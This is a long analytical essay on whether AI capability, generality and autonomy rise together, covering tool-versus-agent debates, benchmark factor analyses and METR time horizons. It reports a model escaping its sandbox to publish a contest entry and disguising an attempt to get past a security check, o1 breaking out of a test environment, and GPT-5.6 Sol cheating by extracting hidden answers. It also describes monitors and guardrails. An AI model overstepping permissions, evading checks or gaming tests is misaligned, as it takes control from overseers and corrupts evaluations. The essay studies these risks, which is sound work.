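The rule based on autonomy alone would require extra monitoring of a Go program that can affect only the game. The rule based on the total would cover a chat model that can't act without a person. Requiring both autonomy and efficacy seems most sensible for this purpose, and a regulator could write that rule only with separate scores. But the profiles alone don't determine whether the threshold should be 3 or 4. That depends on how much harm people will accept and what the monitoring costs.

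The wording of the grades would also cause disputes. A developer wanting to avoid a duty could argue that its agent does slightly less than "the majority" of tasks, or that the changes it makes aren't "substantial". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring causal impact by "empowerment", how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive. On a scale from 0 to 1, impact would be constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive above 0.67. Numerical boundaries would be harder to dispute, but these simply divide the scale into thirds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that choosing and validating measures remains a significant undertaking.

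For contracts, the job itself gave the ALFUS group a better source of cut-offs. The buyer works out how much mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence the job requires, and compares each requirement with what the system can do. The group expected risk to rise with any shortfall. Suppose a job requires 5 on all three scores, and a supplier offers a robot with 8 for missions, 2 for environments and 9 for independence. Its total of 19 exceeds the required 15, so a minimum total would let it through even though it can't cope with the surroundings. Separate minimums would rule it out. This method works less well for general-purpose agents, because the developer doesn't know in advance what jobs people will give them.

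Even the ALFUS group kept a scale from 0 to 10 for high-level communication. At its reference level 7, a system carries out missions as part of a team in highly dynamic surroundings, and people interact with it for 6 to 35 per cent of the time. At level 1, it does simple tasks in static surroundings, with human interaction for 66 to 95 per cent of the time. A robot that does a simple job in a static place but needs its operator only 20 per cent of the time matches level 7 on human interaction and level 1 on task and surroundings. NIST lets users decide the robot's overall level. Short lists of levels also suit developers choosing how an agent should behave, which is the purpose of Feng and colleagues' five levels.

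How much a regulator would lose by using one ladder depends on which profiles real systems have. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scores, with six grades each, allow 1,296 combinations. If real systems fell within a narrow band of these, one cut-off on a single ladder would cover almost the same systems as separate thresholds.

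## The argument that capable systems end up autonomous anyway

Some writers on AI risk argue that capability tends to lead to autonomy, which would confine real systems to a narrow range of profiles. They accept that a developer can build a highly capable system that never acts without approval, but they doubt that such systems will stay competitive, because users will want systems that act and acting helps a system learn. The writer known as Gwern makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Despite its title, the essay is mostly about what developers and their customers will choose.

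In this debate, a tool AI only supplies information, such as a prediction or a plan, and people decide what to do with it. An agent AI takes actions itself. Gwern's example of a tool is a system that learns from past drug research which chemical structures became useful medicines, then predicts whether a new structure will. Doctors still run the trials and decide what to give their patients. Some people hope that even a superintelligent AI would be safe if every AI worked like this, because it could do nothing that people hadn't approved. Gwern thinks this arrangement would be unstable.

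### Why users would prefer systems that act

Gwern points out that people who ask for directions want to reach their destination and would rather not drive. Traders want profits more than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds. An agent that delivers the result is therefore worth more than a tool that explains how to get it, unless the agent is considerably worse at the job.

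Human approval also takes time. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that the other parts take

If a person takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, better software can never make the program more than twice as fast.

Approval therefore takes up a larger share of the time a job needs as systems improve. Suppose software takes nine minutes over each step of a job, and an employee takes one minute to approve it. Dropping the approval would save a tenth of the time, and many firms would rather keep it. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, it needs only 5.4 seconds per step, and approval takes 92 per cent of the total time. The firm and its competitors could then each do the job about 12 times as fast by dropping the approval.

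The person may also eventually stop improving the result. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people chose among the moves they suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people's main remaining job was to prepare the openings. Gwern expects supervisors in other fields to lose their skills similarly, until they introduce more errors than they correct.

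Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. The argument concerns permitted autonomy, and the prediction is that owners will grant more of it as systems improve, although nothing about a capable system forces them to. The prediction is most convincing in fields such as trading, where speed decides who wins, and less so where one mistake can cost more than years of faster work would earn. ExxonMobil, for example, lets its system only give advice on oil-well equipment.

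### Why acting could make a system more capable

Gwern gives more weight to the argument that agents will also be better than tools at answering questions. A system that can choose what to learn from needs less data than one that learns from whatever people supply.

Suppose engineers know that a component fails somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and they want to find the failure temperature to within a tenth of a degree. If they test components at random temperatures, they will need roughly a thousand tests. If they always choose the midpoint between the highest temperature a component has survived and the lowest at which one has failed, ten tests are enough, because each test halves the range. Research on active learning, which Gwern cites, shows more generally that for simple problems of this kind, a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reach an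 error of ε, compared with 1/ε for one that doesn't.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn without trial and error. A record of random movements by a robot arm would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the record could never learn to grip. A system that controls the arm can try its best guess, see how close it came, and try again. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had reached.

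Gwern finds the same advantage at every stage of machine learning. A neural network does better if it can choose which parts of an image to focus on, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on. Networks have also helped design other networks. Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and enough time to benefit from exploring. Gwern admits that such systems are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

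Most of these "actions" have little to do with autonomy in the sense of working without people. A language model that concentrates on one part of a question is choosing an action in Gwern's sense, but there is nothing in that choice for a user to approve. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only in a simulation, and after training it couldn't affect anything outside the game. The argument makes it likely that very capable systems will need to make choices during training, but it doesn't follow that they need freedom to act in the world afterwards.

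The argument is stronger when a system can get good data only from the real world, for instance from laboratory experiments or real customers. Even then, the system can choose the next experiment and let a person decide whether to run it. In the temperature example, that would mean ten approvals. The system would learn just as much from each test, so the remaining disadvantage is again the time spent waiting for people.

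### From answering questions to taking actions

A short program can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. The program sends the model a goal, a list of possible actions and the question of what to do next. The model outputs an action, the program carries it out, and the next question includes the result. This repeats until the model indicates that the job is finished. The model still only answers questions, and nobody has retrained it, but the system as a whole now acts without human involvement.

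In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 post that began much of this debate, a system administrator describes first writing ordinary software that answers a question, then, once the answers are reliable, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator calls this a "natural progression", but adds that learning to do it without the programs causing damage took long experience and many errors.

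The program can't supply the skill needed for a long job, where even rare errors add up. But as models become more reliable, the same simple program turns them into much more capable agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* concludes from this that better tools are an "accelerant" for later agents, even if the tools themselves are largely harmless. It suggests that, because people will build agents anyway, researchers might do better to speed up work on agents and slow work on planning tools, so that influential agents arrive before the tools they can draw on become too powerful. This advice depends entirely on the assumption that nobody can keep the tools from becoming agents.

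A planning tool might also recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of a user who asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources and may be better than anything else at carrying out the plan, so the best plan could be to put the AI in charge. The user can still reject that plan, or ask only for plans that people will carry out. The argument therefore shows why a user might be tempted to make the tool an agent, but not that this has to happen.

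Training can encourage a model to act as well. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents, although it had learned only to predict text. People pursuing goals wrote much of that text, so a model that predicts it well also learns how such people behave. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. If the reward depends on finishing a long task with nobody available to answer questions, training favours finding a way round obstacles over stopping at them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working.

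Within this argument, the effect of training most directly challenges the view that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can remove the program that carries out a model's actions, but can't easily remove a learned habit of working around obstacles. The habit isn't inevitable, though, since a developer could reward a system for stopping when it reaches the limit of what it is allowed to do.

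### Karnofsky's tools

The best-known defence of tool AI is Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which criticised a charity that worked on making future AI safe. Karnofsky thought the charity had assumed without argument that AGI would be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like the result can change the settings or ignore it.

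Karnofsky described tools and agents as both working in two steps. They first calculate, from the data they have, which action would maximise some quantity, such as time saved. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always leave out the instruction to act. He expected this to remain possible for AGI, because nearly all existing software could run as a tool and because intelligence seemed to him to involve scoring the options before acting on one. He said he wasn't highly confident about the second reason.

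He also answered the objection that a tool would need to act to collect data, which is close to Gwern's argument about learning. He replied that a tool could treat its existing data as fixed and explain what further data would be useful and why. People could later remove particular approval steps once they had seen those steps work as intended. This is a plausible way to manage the change, but it would also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

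The charity's reply, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, recast the idea as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Comments under Karnofsky's post objected that a tool may not be much easier to make safe. One commenter wrote that driving directions are probably harmless, but that people might follow a long and complicated plan without understanding what it would do. The most useful plans would often be the hardest to check, so human approval would be a weak safeguard when it was most needed.

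Karnofsky's separation partly holds for language models. A model can't change anything until some program carries out its output, so a developer can still leave out that step. The transparency he hoped for is harder to achieve, because a language model doesn't normally produce a list of options with a score for each. It may also give a convincing explanation that omits the real reason for its answer.

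Karnofsky's argument shows that capability can be separated from autonomy in a large class of software, and gives reasons to expect the same of AGI. It doesn't show that people will build only tools. When others objected that rival teams would race to build agents to gain power, he replied that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones. He thereby conceded that the safer design might not prevail without such measures.

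### Drexler's services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a fuller answer to the claim that agents must outcompete other systems. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with its own task, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. He calls the complete set "comprehensive AI services". Together they could do everything people expect of AGI, including developing new services, without any single system having general abilities and goals of its own.

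The two accounts differ most on how AI improves. Gwern expects systems that act and learn for themselves to pull ahead. Drexler would leave most improvement to research and development, which AI could increasingly automate. One service might choose training data, another design a network and a third test the result, and the product could still be a system that only translates. Exploration would happen during development, so the finished product would not need to explore. Drexler's model includes agents as one kind of product that the services can build, but he argues that AI can keep improving without them.

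He also divides the economic argument by type of decision. In missile guidance or share trading, a one-second delay can mean defeat, so he expects competition to push people into giving AI direct control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, so the people who make them will care more about quality. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so its owner can benefit from its judgement without giving up the choice. If time is short, the owner can pick quickly from the list or approve a plan for surprises in advance.

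This is a good answer to the approval arithmetic. A minute's delay slows work a lot when it comes after every five-second step, but it is trivial before a decision that will guide a company for a year. But the two kinds of decision are not always easy to tell apart. An owner who approves a yearly plan and lets software make thousands of decisions under it has kept strategic control, but the software may still have a great deal of autonomy. The small decisions can also shape strategy if nobody has time to check where they are leading.

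Drexler describes how a developer could organise very general capability without a general agent, and gives economic reasons why this might be competitive. His account is a model of future development, with no working example of comprehensive services. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Advanced services would also make AGI agents easier to build, and he thinks people probably will build them "unless actively prevented".

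Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated. One difference that seems important for his argument is that he had pictured breadth as the product of many specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and plan a project. A developer who starts from such a model already has the breadth and needs only tools and a short program to make a general agent.

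### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would be highly intelligent but would have no goals to pursue in the world. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system might, for instance, explain why a person would lie without having learned to imitate liars, which a model trained on human text may learn to do.

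The proposal directly answers Gwern's argument about learning. Bengio and colleagues maintain that a system can use probabilities to choose an experiment without being an agent that learns from rewards. The system would work out which test should best distinguish between competing theories, and a scientist could then run that test. This keeps the advantage of the ten well-chosen temperature tests over the thousand random ones, while leaving the action to people.

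A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. If the public hears its election forecast, some people may vote differently, and a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would fix the training goal so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They would also ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect, so that influencing the real world would not make its answers more accurate.

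The researchers who proposed Scientist AI expect it to become safer with more computing power. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power would bring the system closer to that solution. By contrast, they cite experiments in which more training made current models more prone to deception. If they are right about Scientist AI, rising capability would not by itself create pressure towards autonomy. But this is a claim about a design, and only a working system could show whether training at large scale behaves as they hope.

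One proposed use of Scientist AI accepts that other people will build agents anyway. The system would act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. The limit would have to take account of how often the agent acts. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each just below the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of serious harm on a given day is nearly 10 per cent. For an agent that works for a long time, the guardrail would therefore also have to consider the actions together.

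Scientist AI is a research plan that makes a reasoned case that intelligence without agency is possible. The case that it is desirable is stronger, because it requires only that superhuman agents pose a serious risk and that there is a safer way to get many of the benefits. Neither argument shows that companies would choose intelligence without agency. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading companies are concentrating on general-purpose agents, and hope to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to take the safer course.

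### Aguirre's triple combination

Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and proposes that nobody build it for now. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he uses "Tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of the three. His definition is broader than Karnofsky's, because it includes autonomous systems as long as they aren't both highly general and highly intelligent.

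| High on | Example | Aguirre's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | Bot that bids in auctions | Among the least problematic |
| Generality only | Small language model | Among the least problematic |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo | Among the least problematic, if very controllable |
| Two of the three | Intelligent, general system that only answers questions | More useful, but riskier and hard to manage |
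| All three | AGI | Should not be built for now |

The examples show that capability, generality and autonomy can be separate in systems that already exist. They are weaker evidence of how long a system will stay in its row. The question-answering system lacks only autonomy to be AGI, and a short program can add it. By contrast, nobody could turn the auction bot into AGI by changing its permissions. The two-property row therefore contains systems at very different distances from the combination Aguirre wants to prevent.

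Aguirre's main proposals include limits on computing power, stricter liability and safety standards. A limit on computing power restricts how capable and general a model can become, but it doesn't stop anyone from giving an existing model more autonomy. To address autonomy, he wants people to make the important decisions, with guarantees on whatever a system does by itself. A guarantee here means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Ideally that reason is a mathematical proof, for instance that people can always shut the system down. At present such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties, though he hopes AI will help to extend them.

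Aguirre acknowledges that this would delay cures for diseases and that some benefits of AGI might have to wait. When he asks whether society could manage powerful tools, his answer is "a clear…maybe". His argument mainly shows that separation is desirable, and his call for legal limits suggests that he doesn't expect it to last without them.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) also argues for a limit, but on autonomy alone. On its three-level scale, a system achieves goals that people have set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own goals. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it develops its own goals without responsible human oversight. It gives 12 arguments against allowing this, and rejects the idea that the limit should ever expire. Nearly all of this concerns what people should permit, and would matter little if they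 could not enforce the limit. The paper also says that autonomous weapons at the middle level could threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversaw them, so its case seems to depend more on oversight than on the level of autonomy.

### Whether systems kept to their permitted autonomy in 2026

All four alternatives depend on systems staying within the limits people set. If a capable agent finds ways around those limits, its actual autonomy can rise even though its owner has permitted nothing new. Evidence from 2026 shows that this happens, but gives little idea of how often.

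OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and that had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their isolated environment. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside that environment.

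In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent about an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, and published its result. Because the instructions conflicted, this is a less clear case than a model inventing its own goal, but the model still broke a restriction that earlier models had left in place. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

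In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised the attempt to get past the check and openly explained this in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Karnofsky's tools have the same problem as agents if people review a long plan only one step at a time.

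OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. This suggests that some of the overreach came from forgotten instructions, which developers can reduce, and not only from a drive to act. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

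These are a company's descriptions of its own model, and they don't include a rate. A handful of incidents could come from a few dozen long tasks or from many thousands, which would make a large difference to the risk. The comparison with earlier models supports the claim that training for long tasks makes a system more persistent. But the earlier models were probably less capable too, and they may also have persisted but failed to find a weakness.

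A rate would have to come from a controlled test, in which a model repeats a task in a simulation and testers count the runs in which it completes an action it had no permission to take. Suppose they run two models 50 times each. The older model oversteps in 3 runs, or 6 per cent, and the newer one in 15, or 30 per cent.

Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred such comparisons, so the two models very probably differ on this test. Two models can't establish a trend, though, because a line fits any two points. A third model could score anywhere, and the testers might find a smaller gap, or none, in a different simulated setting.

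The two rates also couldn't show why the models differ. To complete an unauthorised action, a model must attempt it and then succeed:

rate of unauthorised actions = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If each model made an attempt in 40 per cent of its runs, the older one would reach its 6 per cent by succeeding in 15 per cent of its attempts, and the newer one would reach 30 per cent by succeeding in 75 per cent. The newer model would then be more skilled but no more inclined to exceed its permission. Alternatively, both might succeed in the same share of their attempts, with the newer model making five times as many. Only this second case would show that actual autonomy had risen because the newer model was readier to act without permission. Testers would need to count attempts separately from successes to tell the two cases apart, and to run the same test on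 a series of models to find out whether there is a trend.

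## Whether the three rise together in measured systems

Combining capability, generality and autonomy into a single scale would lose little information if real systems gained all three together. Researchers have measured how strongly capability and generality correlate across large samples of language models. They have much less evidence about autonomy, and most of it comes from the companies that sell the models.

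It is also easy to mistake a correlation across models for a dependence within one model. Suppose each new model from a company is better at mathematics than the last, and the company lets each new one spend more money without approval. Mathematical skill and permission to spend would rise together, yet the company could withdraw the permission without changing the model's mathematical skill. A level scheme can rely on the correlation to track the industry over several years, but not to judge a particular system.

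### One number for many tests

The best-known attempt to express general capability as one number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Few models have been tested on all of them, so a simple average would penalise models tested on the harder ones. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams.

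Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects the two:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores change with capability on either side of that point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calculates a model's number only from benchmark scores, so the model's release date and the computing power behind it have no direct effect.

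The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write that this is "of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity.

The assumption largely determines how capability relates to generality. Suppose a model passes a benchmark if it scores at least 50 per cent, and five benchmarks have difficulties of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160. The formula implies that a model with a capability of 135 passes two of them and a model at 155 passes four. The number of benchmarks passed never falls as capability rises, and two models with the same capability always pass the same ones. The index therefore can't show that capability and generality rise together, because that follows from the formula. The evidence is how well the formula matches real scores.

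Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and its predictions matched the scores fairly well. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

The errors follow a pattern, though. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that companies optimise their models for different skills. They also cite Greg Burnham's finding that two components, general capability and what he called "Claudiness", explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. Claudiness is a profile of strong coding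 and weaker vision and mathematics.

### How much one factor explains

Factor analysis tests more directly whether one number is enough to summarise a model's results. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that the method separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. Psychologists developed it after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. When it is applied to AI, the test-takers are models. If one factor explains most of the variation, a model's results on a few tests are a good guide to its results on the rest.

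Published estimates of that share range from a third to nine tenths. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a strong general factor, but fitting the data required a second, weaker one. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) tested models in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19.

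| Analysis | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | Tasks from HELM, a broad collection | 33% (the other two explain 31% and 17%) |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 12 tests | 65.6% |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | 8 tasks in Danish | 75% |
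| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 common benchmarks | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 common benchmarks | 90% |

These percentages need a baseline, because the largest factor explains something even when the tests are unrelated. The Danish analysis and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* got their figures from principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the largest component explains:

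share of variation = (1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of tests

If five tests were unrelated, a single factor would still account for 20 per cent of the variation in scores. A share of 90 per cent with five tests implies a typical correlation between tests of about 0.88, and 75 per cent with eight tests implies about 0.71, both of which are high. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that psychologists usually attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human test scores to a general factor.

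The share also depends on which models are in the sample. If children aged 5 to 15 took the same arithmetic and spelling tests, their scores would rise together mainly because older children do better at both. The link would be weaker among ten-year-olds. Similarly, a sample that runs from small, old language models to large, new ones will probably produce a big general factor, even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths. A high share is good evidence that progress has been broad, but it is less useful for ranking two current models.

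How closely scores rise together also depends on which tests are used. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75 per cent figure partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since many seem to measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, which tests programming, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge that was not among its five main benchmarks. This may be because the models with both scores were already close to the maximum on HumanEval, leaving little variation to compare.

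The three-factor result comes from only 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews the earlier analyses. Comprehension also correlated with the other two factors, at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Even so, the result is a useful warning about OpenAI's proposal to base capability thresholds mainly on perplexity, because tests of how well a model predicts text defined the language-modelling factor, and in these older models that factor was only a moderate guide to the other two.

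Together, the analyses support a rough ranking of language models by general capability, with generality rising alongside it. This finding doesn't extend to other kinds of AI. The samples couldn't include a chess engine, for example, because it can't take a test of general knowledge, and adding such systems would break the pattern.

### Uneven scores within one model

A model can still be much better at some tasks than at others. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The same model scored about 60 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. These percentages alone don't establish that the model's abilities are uneven, though the gap strongly suggests it.

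Under Epoch AI's formula, if both tests have a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 97.6 per cent on a test with a difficulty of 123 and 60 per cent on one with a difficulty of 156. A perfectly even model could therefore produce both of Astra's scores if command-line work were harder for AI models in general. Showing that Astra is uneven would require comparing its scores with those of other models on the same two tests.

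Even tests of equal difficulty can give different percentages. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but different slopes:

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The weaker model seems to be better at WeirdML and the stronger one at ARC-AGI, although by assumption neither has any special talent.

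Guessing and faulty questions distort percentages too. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses every answer gets about 25 per cent. If some of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model can't reach 100 per cent. According to *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score counts as one. Correcting for guessing alone turns a raw score of 40 per cent on a four-option test into 20 per cent.

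A model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar puzzle environments, the same model, Astra, scored 99.9 per cent with one set of supporting software and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral set, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Such a score describes the model together with its tools and memory, so it partly measures agency.

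Converting everything to the ECI scale removes only some of these problems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. A ten-point rise at the top of the ECI scale may therefore be a larger or smaller gain in ability than a ten-point rise lower down.

Comparisons with people give clearer evidence of unevenness, because they use the same standard for every task. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers two kinds of task with different results. Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that software can check automatically, such as coding, but did worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's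 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Training probably explains part of this difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each answer immediately, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks with checkable answers, so a general factor based mostly on such tests would not reflect the weakness.

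### The length of task a model can complete alone

METR's time horizon, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures unaided ability, the kind of capability that the case for a single ladder depends on most. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times without human help. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

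The horizon is the time a person would need for a task, not the time the agent takes. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

The time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 and a half hours for a 50 per cent success rate and just over one hour for 80 per cent. METR later corrected a mistake that affected its estimates, but the example still shows a steep fall. Extrapolating the same curve would give a horizon of about three minutes at 95 per cent. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

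A 50 per cent horizon may be all a programmer needs to know when the work is easy to check and a failed attempt does little harm. It is a poor guide to what an agent could safely do unsupervised, since the agent would fail half the jobs of that length. Capability on this measure can rise a long way before it justifies giving an agent much more permission to act unsupervised.

Task length is also only a rough measure of difficulty. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The length of a job therefore gives little indication of which group it belongs to.

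The estimates also depend on METR's choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task collection in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed.

Even so, time horizons follow general capability closely. Ho and colleagues used capability scores to predict the logarithm of the time horizon and found an R² of 0.85. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, near METR's estimate. This is the best statistical support for the view that unaided ability rises with general capability. But the models came out over several years, during which both measures rose, so the earlier caution about children of different ages applies here too. The two measures also overlap, because many of the benchmarks behind the capability scores test coding and reasoning, which METR's software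 tasks require.

For the most capable models, the horizon now depends partly on how testers treat cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. Cheating here meant exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task did not allow. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated three horizons from the same runs:

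| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and excluding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

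The three figures measure different things. A manager who wants software written properly should count cheating as failure, because the model did not do the work. Counting it as success comes closer to measuring how often the model gets the rewarded result by any means it can find. This choice also brings in behaviour the model had no permission for, so a number meant to measure ability partly reflects whether the model follows the rules.

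### From test results to real research

Figures from real work at AI companies are lower than those from benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026, a Russian news report). OpenAI cautions that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

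Success also varied widely with the type of work:

| Type of task at OpenAI | Share completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The types of task may not be equally hard, so these percentages share some of the weaknesses of benchmark scores. They are still more useful to a manager than a single average, because they come from jobs the company wanted done.

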